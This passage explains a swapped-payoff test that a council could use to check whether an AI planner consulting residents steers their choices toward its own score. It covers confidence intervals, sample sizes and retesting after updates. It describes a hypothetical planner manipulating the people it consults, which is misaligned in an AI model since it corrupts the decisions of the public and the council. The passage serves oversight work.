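Any single result could also be due to chance, so a surprising one needs repeating.

A pass puts an upper limit on how much steering there could be, and a larger test gives a tighter limit. Suppose the evaluator tests 170 people in each group and 40 per cent of each group choose frequent service. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 points, and a 10-point shift could decide a close vote. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 2,050 people in each group. The council should therefore decide before the test how large a shift it could tolerate, and report the interval as well as the pass.

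The result applies only to one version of the planner, consulting one population about one kind of question. It does not show that the incentive is gone. If the causal diagram still has a path from the consultation through the verdict to the score, a retrained or more capable planner may find a way to use it, so the council has to repeat the test after each significant update.

A planner that fails the swapped-payoff test has probably steered people, but the test alone does not show that it manipulated them or intended to. Someone has to read the messages and decide what was wrong with them. The council can hand the question and the panel to someone other than the planner without waiting for that decision.
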